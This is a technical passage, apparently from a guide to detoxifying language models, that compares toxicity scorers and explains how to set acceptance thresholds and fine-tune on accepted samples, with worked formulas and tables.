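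The loop can still rank samples when the classifier is poorly calibrated, but poor calibration changes what any acceptance threshold means. Developers can correct the calibration by labelling some of their own samples. Wu and Resnick recommend oversampling rare score ranges. In their simulations, they sampled up to 200 texts from each tenth of the scale and fitted a logistic curve to convert scores to probabilities. Such a curve is reliable only for text similar to the text it was fitted on, so completions of ordinary and provocative prompts may need separate curves.

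### Missing context

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Some work used it for both, which makes overfitting to the classifier hard to detect. The other papers used it as a baseline for new classifiers, applied it to online discussions or criticised it.

One of their main objections is that Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. An exchange of insults gets the same score whether it is between friends or enemies. The review links this design to several kinds of error, including those on dialect and identity terms. In an earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed hate speech expressed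 in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged replies that opposed hate speech.

A classifier that scores only the completion can miss abuse that depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, every single one of them" is harmless by itself but abusive if the prompt asked whether all members of a religion are criminals. Scoring the prompt and completion together can catch this, but an offensive prompt may then raise the score so much that even a polite reply is classified as offensive.

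Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The 1,000-token documents that Wang and colleagues generated for SGEAT are roughly eight times as long. Where that limit applies, developers have to split long samples and score each part to detect abuse past the cutoff.

### Comparing the scorers

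Other scorers see more context, but they cost more to run and have different weaknesses.

| Scorer | What it reads | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | One short text | Free, about 0.1 seconds per request | Misses coded hate and changes without notice |
| Detoxify | One short text | Free, runs on the developer's own computer | Flags swearing whatever the intent |
| Reward model | Prompt and completion | Requires preference data and a large model | Scores have no fixed scale |
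| Guard model | Prompt, completion and a list of prohibited content | Usually several billion parameters | Misses harm outside its categories |
| Language model as judge | Anything that fits in its prompt | Usually the slowest | Errors vary greatly with the model and instructions |

Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Detoxify and Perspective scores on a set of tweets, compared with 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) found that Detoxify and Perspective ranked text from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model almost identically. Because Detoxify was trained on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, this agreement shows that one can replace the other but not that either is accurate. The Hugging Face model card for Detoxify's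 *unbiased toxic roberta* warns that the model is likely to classify swearing as toxic even when the author is joking or being self-deprecating.

Classifiers built for comment sections also perform worse on conversations. *Optimus* (2025) measured F1, which combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Perspective averaged 70% and OpenAI's moderation service averaged 74.5%. Both scored lower than the researchers' own classifiers, which were based on Llama 2 Chat.

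**Reward models** learn from comparisons between pairs of answers instead of a label for each answer. In the usual design, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves this probability unchanged, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself, and developers must set a threshold by inspecting examples. If the people comparing answers considered helpfulness as well as safety, a useful answer may get a high reward even if it contains an offensive remark. Training on safety comparisons alone reduces this problem.

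**Guard models** are language models trained to decide whether a prompt or answer is unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are widely used examples. Sources differ on how far developers can adapt them. Hartmann and colleagues say both take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt, but *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists neither as supporting user-defined categories. Both could be right if developers can edit the policy but the models were trained only on a standard set of categories. *TRACE* does list some newer models as supporting user-defined categories, including one based on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

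Guard models tend to raise few false alarms but miss a good deal of harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmless.

| Model | Type | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% |
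| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose | 85% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | General-purpose | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General-purpose | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General-purpose | 10% | 19% |

In a loop, a scorer like ShieldGemma would let much of the harmful text into the training set, while Llama 3.1 8B would discard most of the harmless text. However, the benchmarks cover much more than offensive language. One tests judgments about whether everyday actions are immoral, which guard models were not built to make, so their miss rates on insults and hate speech may be lower.

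*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reached a more favourable result for guard models. In content moderation, the best guard models matched the best general-purpose models, with detection rates of 93% to 96% and similarly few false positives. The typical guard model was also about five times as fast. The test of harmful requests excluded borderline cases, which probably explains part of the difference from Hu's results. These cases matter in a loop because a model that is already fairly polite produces few blatant insults.

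Guard models' confidence doesn't match their accuracy either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average gap across seven benchmarks of about 10 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 12 for ShieldGemma 9B. The paper's own guard model had a gap of 9 points. Hu found gaps of 13 to 37 points for the five general-purpose models in the main ranking.

**Language models as judges** can take into account the whole conversation, a detailed policy and an explanation of the setting. They also often match human judgement better than a trained toxicity classifier does. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared such a classifier with six language models on rewritten toxic sentences in nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which the classifier agreed with human ratings better than all six language models did, and its correlations in the other languages were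 poor.

The model that wrote the samples can also judge them. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* first tested whether models could recognise toxic statements about social groups in a dataset called ToxiGen. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless statements and missed none of the toxic ones. But when the researchers used ToxiGen statements as prompts, 39.5% of the same model's responses scored above 0.5 on Perspective. A model can therefore recognise offensive text much more reliably than it avoids writing it, and self-judging depends on this difference.

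The 1.1% is hard to reconcile with the 85% that Hu measured for the same model. Hu used different instructions and averaged over seven benchmarks, including ToxiGen. The two results do not show which difference mattered more, but they do show that a judge's error rate in one setting is a poor guide to its performance in another. Hu also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before deciding, which made much more balanced errors, flagging 17% of harmless items and missing 21% of harmful ones. If a model that judges its own samples does not recognise an expression as offensive, it will approve its own use of that expression in every round, and no change of instructions is sure to prevent this.

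### How retraining changed old results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without public version numbers and did not announce every change. Wu and Resnick noticed that many comments began scoring much lower in May 2022. Lees and colleagues had described a new Perspective model three months earlier, so its introduction is a likely cause of the drop.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts dataset. They resubmitted its texts in February 2023.

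| Measure | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, though the counts in their table give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the other direction.

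Because the classifier changes over time, old and new scores are not directly comparable. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.33, but the same completions scored 0.24 a few months later. A researcher who compared new scores for one method with published scores for another could report a large improvement that came entirely from changes in the classifier. Rescoring also made fine-tuning on filtered web text look better relative to the other methods, and UDDIA look worse.

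Rescoring also changed how models ranked. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for only 13 models, but this changed the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its outputs were the same.

If the provider updates the classifier between two rounds of the loop and scores fall, more samples pass the same threshold, and the model appears to have improved even if its output has not changed. To detect this, developers can rescore a fixed set of texts before each round.

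### After Perspective API closes

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool as the reasons, and says Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the experiments of Gehman and colleagues or Wang and colleagues exactly. Researchers will still be able to train the models and generate completions, but they won't be able to score them with the original classifier. The classifier versions used for the older results were no longer available even before the closure.

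Hartmann and colleagues preserved part of the record by releasing Perspective scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. The archive contains identifiers and scores, but users must get the texts from the original datasets. Researchers can run another classifier on those texts and estimate how its scores correspond to Perspective's. The estimate will be less reliable for completions from a newly trained model, whose style may differ from that of the scored texts. Researchers also cannot use it to reconstruct the classifier as it was in 2020.

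New loops need a different scorer, and loops already started with Perspective need one for their remaining rounds. Switching to another online service could repeat the problem. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard model name always refers to the latest version, so the classifier behind it can change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, and human labels for new evaluations where possible. A developer can store a copy of an open-weight model and use it unchanged in every round. If the scorer is a guard model or a language model acting as judge, its written policy and instructions must also be saved and kept unchanged, because editing them changes which samples pass.

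## Setting the acceptance threshold

Developers must decide which scored samples are good enough to train on. A lenient threshold leaves offensive text in the training set, while a strict one discards harmless text and may leave no examples for the prompts most likely to produce offensive output.

### Rules for accepting samples

The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff, such as accepting every completion with a toxicity score of 0.3 or lower. A best-fraction rule ranks the whole batch and accepts a fixed share. SGEAT, for example, kept the less toxic half. This rule determines the size of the training set but not its quality. If 60% of a batch is offensive, the best half is at least one-fifth offensive, even with a perfect classifier.

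Best-of-K ranks completions only against others for the same prompt, so it works with reward models, whose scores have no fixed scale. It differs most from a fixed threshold when all the completions for a prompt are offensive.

| Rule | What enters the training set | If every completion of a prompt is offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | Everything that meets the cutoff | The prompt drops out |
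| Best fraction of the batch | A set share of all samples | The prompt usually drops out, unless the batch has too few clean samples |
| Best-of-K | One completion per prompt | The least offensive one enters |
| Best-of-K with a minimum score | At most one completion per prompt | The prompt drops out |
| Rising cutoff | Fewer and better samples at each step | The prompt drops out, and harder prompts follow as the cutoff rises |
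| Joint cutoffs | Samples that are both safe and helpful | The prompt drops out, as it does if the only safe answers are unhelpful |

These outcomes assume that the classifier recognises the offensive completions.

Many prompts can drop out of the training set because none of their outputs are accepted. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and only about 5,000 problems had a correct one. They also accepted at most 10 solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Training helped most on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It helped less on harder problems, perhaps because they supplied few examples.

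Developers can try to get passing samples for such prompts by giving the model extra help during sampling, but some of those samples may pass for the wrong reason. When Singh and colleagues showed the model the correct answer in early experiments, it wrote many more solutions that had the correct result but faulty reasoning. Similarly, a model told to be polite might pass a toxicity classifier by giving an evasive answer.

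### Raising the cutoff during training

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a rising cutoff for machine translation. They sampled a large batch of translations, scored them with a reward model and fine-tuned on the same batch several times, each time raising the minimum reward through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reusing the batch saves compute because sampling takes a lot of it. The accepted set shrinks at each step, so they also lowered the learning rate to limit overfitting.

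The first cutoff must be above the current model's average reward. Every accepted sample is then better than average, and a model that reproduces the accepted set has a higher average reward than before.

On German-to-English translation, the starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on the whole batch raised it to 71.9, and four steps with rising cutoffs raised it to 77.8. Selection therefore produced most of the gain. However, the reward model that selected the samples also measured the improvement.

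Gulcehre and colleagues also tried accepting only the top percentiles of samples for each sentence, so that difficult sentences would still have training data. This gave similar results. Gains levelled off once the cutoff passed the 90th percentile. With a pass-or-fail score, raising the cutoff has no effect, because every cutoff between 0 and 1 accepts the same samples.

*ReST-RL* (2025), tested mainly on programming, keeps only the beginnings of selected samples. The model writes new endings for them and is trained on those endings with online reinforcement learning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addresses samples that earn a high reward through a lucky guess. It identifies sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards, then trains on the best sample that uses one of these sequences. Neither method targets offensive language, but keeping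 the top-scoring sample out of many also favours samples that a toxicity classifier scored too well by chance.

### Requiring safety and helpfulness together

A safety cutoff alone tends to favour refusals, because a refusal is rarely offensive. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which trains a chat model against automatically written attacks, therefore used two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. An answer entered the training set only if both scores exceeded their cutoffs.

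In one example, the model was asked for a tweet claiming that everyone in San Francisco takes hard drugs. It called the claim a harmful stereotype and refused. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it failed. In another example, an answer about avoiding taxes explained that evasion is illegal and listed questions about legal savings. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it passed.

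In the third example, a user asked for English and Spanish swearwords so that parents would know what not to say in front of children. The model listed them, and its answer received a safety score of 0.02. Many readers would consider that answer harmless, but no reasonable threshold would accept it. Changing the threshold cannot correct a scorer that gives harmless text such a low score.

A second cutoff also reduces the number of accepted answers. Suppose 60% of answers are safe enough and 50% are helpful enough. If the two properties are independent, 30% pass both cutoffs, but the share could be as low as 10% if safe answers tend to be unhelpful. Ge and colleagues sometimes had too few accepted answers and did not want to lower their standards, so in the first round they added answers that the model wrote with a safety instruction in its prompt. In the last round they drew several answers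 per prompt at different temperatures and chose randomly among those that passed.

### What a cutoff accepts and rejects

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 10,000 completions, of which 200 (2%) are offensive. The classifier catches 90% of the offensive completions and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless ones, so it rejects 180 offensive and 490 harmless completions. The accepted set contains 9,330 completions, of which 20 are offensive.

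Only 0.2% of accepted completions are offensive, about one-tenth of the original rate, but 73% of rejected completions are harmless. Harmless completions outnumber offensive ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produces more rejections than all the offensive completions do.

The next table compares this cutoff, a toxicity score of 0.5, with a more lenient and a stricter one.

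| Reject scores above | Offensive text caught | Harmless text flagged | Completions accepted | Offensive share of accepted | Harmless share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 1% | 9,762 | 0.61% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 9,330 | 0.21% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 25% | 7,354 | 0.05% | 93% |

Each time the cutoff is lowered, more harmless completions are removed for each additional offensive one. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 removes 40 more offensive completions and 392 more harmless ones, or about 10 harmless completions for each offensive one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 removes only 16 more offensive completions, along with about 120 harmless ones for each.

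For any batch, let π be the offensive share, c the share of offensive text that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless text that it flags. Then

offensive share of accepted = π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f)],

harmless share of rejected = (1 − π)f / [πc + (1 − π)f].

Both shares depend on π, so the same cutoff has different effects on different prompts. Suppose provocative prompts produce a batch that is 40% offensive, and the classifier still catches 90% of the offensive text and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless text. The accepted set is now 6.6% offensive, while only 7.7% of the rejected text is harmless. A cutoff that is reasonable for ordinary prompts can be too lenient for provocative ones, which is a good reason to set a separate cutoff for each.

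Discarding harmless samples does little damage if the losses are random, because the developer can generate more. It does more damage if the discarded samples share a subject or a way of speaking, because the model is then trained on fewer examples of it.

### How far one round can move the model

The acceptance rate also determines how much a round asks the model to change. Let p again be the original distribution, p⁺ the distribution of accepted samples and α the acceptance rate. If the fine-tuned model fits p⁺ exactly, its KL divergence from the original is

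KL = Σ p⁺(y|x) ln [p⁺(y|x) / p(y|x)] = Σ p⁺(y|x) ln (1/α) = −ln α.

The ratio inside the logarithm is 1/α for every accepted completion, and the probabilities in p⁺ sum to one, so the expression simplifies to −ln α. The three cutoffs in the illustration give 0.02, 0.07 and 0.31 nats.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using it on a batch's average acceptance rate can be misleading. If one prompt has an acceptance rate of 95% and another has 5%, the average is 50%, for which the formula gives a change of 0.69 nats. Calculated separately, the changes are 0.05 and 3.00 nats, so the mean is 1.52 nats and almost all the change is on the difficult prompt.

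For best-of-K, let u be the share of the model's possible completions that score below a given one. If no two completions have the same score and none is very likely, u is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample. The best of K samples then has the density Ku^(K−1), and the divergence is

KL = ∫₀¹ Ku^(K−1) ln (Ku^(K−1)) du = ln K − (K − 1)/K.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which earlier papers often treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large K becomes, the model can at most produce the better output every time, a change of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

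By the same reasoning, if a judge only passes or fails samples and best-of-K chooses randomly among those that pass, the divergence never exceeds −ln α. The formula is usually accurate when scores are detailed and completions are long. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2K(K − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely completion. With K = 32 and no completion more likely than one in a million, the error is at most 0.002 nats.

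The next table compares best-of-K with a cutoff that accepts the top 1/K of everything the model could write for a prompt. Both accept one sample in K on average. The last column gives Beirami and colleagues' upper limit on how often the best-of-K sample scores higher than an ordinary one.

| K | Best-of-K, maximum KL in nats | Accepting the top 1/K, KL in nats | Maximum win rate of best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|
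| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 2.08 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 3.47 | 97% |

Best-of-K changes the model less because some groups of K contain no outstanding sample, so it accepts a mediocre one. The table also shows diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 32 samples doubles the maximum divergence but raises the maximum win rate by only eight percentage points. Dong and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a full training run. Their chat model's average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32.

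### Why actual training moves the model less, or more

These formulas describe a model that fits the accepted set exactly, which brief fine-tuning does not achieve. Kang, Just and colleagues (2024) argue in *Get More for Less* that light fine-tuning on a small dataset produces a model that reflects a mixture of the new data, with weight λ between 0 and 1, and the pretraining data, with weight 1 − λ.

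Suppose half the samples pass, and the model is fine-tuned on a mixture that gives accepted samples a weight λ of 0.3 and pretraining data the rest. If the original model's output stands in for the pretraining data, text that the classifier would reject falls from 50% of the output to 35%, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.05 nats. With accepted samples alone, the figures would be zero and 0.69 nats. A stricter threshold can partly compensate for a small λ, which may help explain why developers reject more than the plainly offensive samples.

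Kang and colleagues also question whether training text should resemble the desired output. In their example, a model was trained on 99% cats and 1% dogs, but its task requires equal knowledge of both. Fine-tuning it on half cats and half dogs would waste half the data on cats, which it already knows. Clean completions of easy prompts also teach the model little, so the balance of prompts in the accepted set matters as well as the threshold.

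Training can also move the model further than the formula predicts. Many passes over a small accepted set teach the model those particular texts rather than the wider range of text that would pass. To measure the actual divergence, developers can sample from the trained model and average ln(p_new/p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models give each sample.

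Dong and colleagues penalized divergence from the original model by subtracting β ln(p_new/p_old) from each sample's reward before ranking, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β kept the model closer to the original but lowered its final reward, from 2.14 with no penalty to 2.03 at β = 0.1. Perplexity hardly changed. A developer without a firm limit on divergence therefore has little reason to use the penalty, which also requires extra computation.

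### How strict published thresholds were

SGEAT discarded half its samples, although only about 2% had scored as toxic. One argument for this strict rule is that removing only the toxic samples would hardly have changed the training target. Scores below 0.5 are also informative, since a text that scores 0.4 is more likely to offend than one that scores 0.05. But the experiment had no unfiltered comparison, so it cannot show how much the extra strictness helped.

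Ge and colleagues varied the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and the helpfulness threshold from 0 to 0.6, which changed both the amount and the quality of the training data. The best values were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. Accepting more data did not always produce a better model, but safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable across the whole range. Ge and colleagues concluded that their method was not sensitive to the thresholds.

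That is encouraging for developers who cannot test many values, but the evidence is limited. The automatic evaluation used the same two reward models that selected the data, so it could not detect harmless speech that both models scored too low. In translation, by contrast, Gulcehre and colleagues found that the schedule of cutoffs and the number of training steps greatly affected the final reward. Their cutoffs went up to 0.99 and they trained repeatedly on smaller and smaller sets, which probably made the choice of cutoffs matter more.

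The most detailed study of strict cutoffs concerns fictional injuries, not offensive speech. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short story excerpts and used a classifier to block any continuation that introduced an injury. They looked for the strictest cutoff that had little effect on writing quality, which they measured by having people compare filtered and unfiltered continuations. If people preferred the filtered version 50% of the time, filtering had not reduced quality. They required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate to stay above 48%.

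The resulting cutoffs blocked any continuation with an injury score above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test set of about 100,000 continuations, of which 2.4% contained injuries, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly flagged 24.5% of the harmless continuations. About 91% of what it rejected was therefore harmless. Readers still preferred the filtered continuations 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

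A story can usually continue in many harmless ways, so losing a quarter of them matters little on any one prompt. Some prompts had no acceptable continuation, including one set in a place that smelled of blood and rotting flesh. The system stopped after 100 attempts, and the researchers counted each of these cases as a loss in quality.

This result supports strict cutoffs for a run-time filter more than for the loop. Ziegler and colleagues did not train the story generator on the accepted text, so it could still write everything the filter blocked. A model trained on the accepted text would learn to avoid the harmless quarter as well. Comparing continuations one pair at a time would also not reveal that a subject had disappeared from the output. The researchers call for tests on other kinds of open-ended writing.

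Their method of comparing classifiers is easier to transfer. They trained 25 versions of each classifier and chose the one that missed the fewest injuries at a cutoff limiting the KL divergence to 0.5 nats. If every prompt has the same acceptance rate, this cutoff accepts 61% of samples. Comparing classifiers at the same divergence is fairer than at the same score, because the same score can be a strict cutoff for one classifier and a lenient one for another.

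### A procedure for choosing the threshold

Developers can choose a threshold from a few hundred to a few thousand human labels, preferably before the first round.

**1. Labeling samples from each score range.** This step is to generate a batch with the prompts intended for training, score it, divide the scores into bands and label texts from every band, with most of the labels close to the likely cutoff. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each test item and a third settle disagreements, which is sensible for borderline text. The table below divides the 10,000 invented completions from the earlier illustration into bands.

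| Toxicity score | Completions | Offensive | Offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 238 | 140 | 59% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 432 | 40 | 9% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1,976 | 16 | 0.8% |
| Below 0.2 | 7,354 | 4 | 0.05% |

**2. Estimating both error rates.** Multiplying the offensive share in each band by the number of completions there estimates how many are offensive, and the rest count as harmless. Adding up these counts on each side of a possible cutoff gives the share of offensive text that the classifier catches and the share of harmless text that it flags.

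The lowest band needs particular care because it is so large. If none of 200 labelled texts from it is offensive, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 110 offensive completions, far more than the 20 assumed in the illustration for the whole accepted set. Labelling texts near the cutoff helps to place it, but finding coded abuse that the classifier misses requires labelling texts that score far below it.

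**3. The estimates should be repeated by topic and dialect.** A false-positive rate of 5% overall could be 4% for most harmless text and 29% for a dialect that makes up 4% of it. Small groups need extra labels because estimates from few examples are imprecise. Five errors in 100 harmless texts are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, while 25 errors in 500 narrow the range to about 3% to 7%. If one group has a much higher rate, it is better to improve the classifier or have people review that group's rejected texts than to loosen the cutoff for all text.

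**4. Checking the yield.** Counting the accepted completions for each prompt, not just for the whole batch, shows which prompts have none, and those prompts are worth reading. If they are the provocative ones, it is better to draw more completions or change how the model generates them before lowering the standard. It also helps to calculate −ln α for each group of prompts. A value near zero means the round will change little, and a value of several nats means the training set represents only a small part of what the model would write.

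**5. Choosing the cutoff.** The cutoff depends on C, the number of harmless samples you are willing to lose to remove one offensive sample. Rejecting a score band is worthwhile if more than 1/(1 + C) of its samples are offensive. With C = 50, this limit is about 2%. In the table, 9% of samples in the band from 0.5 to 0.7 are offensive, compared with 0.8% in the band from 0.2 to 0.5, so only the higher band should be rejected and the cutoff is 0.5.

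If the budget allows, it is worth training one model with this cutoff and another with a more lenient one, then having people compare their output without knowing which is which. If the lenient model is no more offensive, it is the better choice because its training set keeps more harmless speech.

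## Fine-tuning on the scored samples

After scoring the samples, developers use them to change the model's parameters. The simplest method is to train on only the accepted samples. Other methods also use the rejected samples, which can reduce offensive output further but makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful.

### The loss on accepted samples

Write p_θ for the model in training, where θ stands for its parameters. Suppose N samples pass the threshold, each with a prompt x and a completion y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is

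L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ Σ_t ln p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

The outer sum runs over the accepted samples and the inner sum over the tokens of each completion. The tokens before position t are written y_<t. Training lowers the loss by making each accepted token more probable in its context. For example, a completion whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 adds −ln 0.02, or 3.9, to the sum. If training raises the last probability to 0.3, the contribution falls to 2.8.

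The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this is also the loss for instruction tuning, which uses example answers to teach a model to respond to requests. The loss usually leaves out the prompt's tokens. This matters in detoxification because many prompts are deliberately offensive, and training on them would teach the model to write insults.

However, the loss must include the token that ends the completion. When Chaudhry (2026) initially left it out in *Is it RL or Data?*, up to 36% of validation answers ran to the length limit.

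### Why this is a policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y|x) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible completions and r(y) is the reward for completion y. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ p_θ(y|x) r(y) ∇ln p_θ(y|x).

Developers estimate the policy gradient by drawing completions from the model and averaging r(y) ∇ln p_θ(y|x), where r(y) is the reward for completion y. If accepted completions have a reward of 1 and rejected ones have 0, the rejected ones contribute nothing, and the estimate is the acceptance rate α times the average of ∇ln p_θ(y|x) over the accepted samples. This equals −α∇L, where L is the fine-tuning loss, the average of −ln p_θ(y|x) over the same accepted samples. A gradient-descent step on the fine-tuning loss is therefore also a policy-gradient step,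 apart from its size.

For example, suppose a model can write only three completions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier rejects the third. The model computes one number for each completion and converts these numbers to probabilities with the temperature formula at T = 1. The policy gradient for the three numbers is +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. The gradient from fine-tuning on accepted samples is +0.125, +0.075 and −0.20, which is the policy gradient divided by the acceptance rate of 0.8.

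Several papers use this connection to compare training methods. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the supervised fine-tuning gradient with the policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and several reinforcement-learning algorithms in one framework, where they differ in the source of the samples and the weight of each sample's gradient. Capping the number of accepted samples per prompt changes those weights and gives difficult prompts more influence than they would have under the policy gradient.

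The match is exact only for the first step, while the model in training is still the model that wrote the samples. After that, a correct policy gradient would multiply each sample's contribution by u = p_θ(y|x) / p_old(y|x), where p_old is the model that wrote it. Plain fine-tuning omits this factor. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that it still maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + ln u:

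J(θ) = E_old[u r] ≥ E_old[r (1 + ln u)].

E_old is the average over samples from the old model. On the right-hand side, only the log-probability of accepted samples depends on θ, and fine-tuning raises it. The two sides are equal at u = 1, but the gap between them grows as the model changes. At u = 4, for instance, 1 + ln u is only about 2.4. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the source of its samples, which is a reason to keep each round short.

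The two methods can also produce different models. Any model that writes only acceptable text earns the maximum reward, even if it just repeats one polite sentence. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model matches p⁺, which keeps all acceptable text in its original proportions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) expresses this as minimising the KL divergence from p⁺ to the model, which grows without limit if the model stops producing some kind of accepted text. In principle, this protects the variety of harmless speech that passes the classifier, but the same paper points out that training uses a finite pool of samples, which the model can overfit.

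The connection is weaker for text that the model did not write. *GFT* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on such text corresponds to a policy gradient in which each text has a weight of 1/p_θ(y|x). Improbable texts therefore affect the model most and make training noisier. The result applies to comments written by people and, to a lesser degree, to completions that a model wrote with a hidden instruction to be polite.

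### What the rejected samples could add

With unlimited samples from the current model, discarding the rejected ones, which amounts to giving them a reward of 0, would lose nothing. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so rewards of 1 and −1 update the model in the same direction as rewards of 1 and 0.

Real training uses a limited number of samples, and the same parameters produce both accepted and rejected text. Raising the probability of "called me a genius for watering at noon" may also raise that of "called me an idiot for watering at noon", because the sentences share most of their words. Only the rejected sample would show the model which word to avoid. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) adds that training without negative examples keeps the model closer to the one that wrote the samples, which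 limits how much it can improve before developers have to generate a new batch. Discarding rejected samples also wastes the computing time spent on them.

Training on every sample in a stored batch, with a negative reward for the rejected ones, is unstable. The objective then includes −ln p_θ(y|x) for each rejected sample, and this term has no upper limit. Lowering a rejected sample's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion gains 13.8 nats, as much as raising an accepted sample's probability from one in a million to certainty. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by suppressing text the model would almost never write anyway, and this eventually damages the model's parameters. The problem does not arise when every sample comes from the current model, because text that has become improbable stops appearing in the samples.

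Le Roux and colleagues solve this by multiplying each rejected sample's gradient by p_θ/p_old, capped at 1, so that the sample affects training less as it becomes less likely. Accepted samples keep their full weight. On mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, the uncorrected method made the model worse as training moved it away from its samples, while the corrected method kept improving it.

Chaudhry compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, which learns from failures as well as successes. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same prompts, at most 100, to compute one whole number from a series of instructions. GRPO was 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the prompt set. On one set it reached 77.8%, compared with 66.9% for fine-tuning and 67.3% for the original model. Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems, which made up only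 595 of the 7,961 correct samples available for fine-tuning from the mixed-difficulty prompts.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the failed samples, because GRPO also drew fresh samples 300 times while fine-tuning used a single batch. Three rounds of fine-tuning recovered about 30% of the gap. Chaudhry cites other researchers who found filtered fine-tuning competitive with GRPO when it drew new samples at every iteration. In the 2026 safety comparison, fine-tuning did better than GRPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

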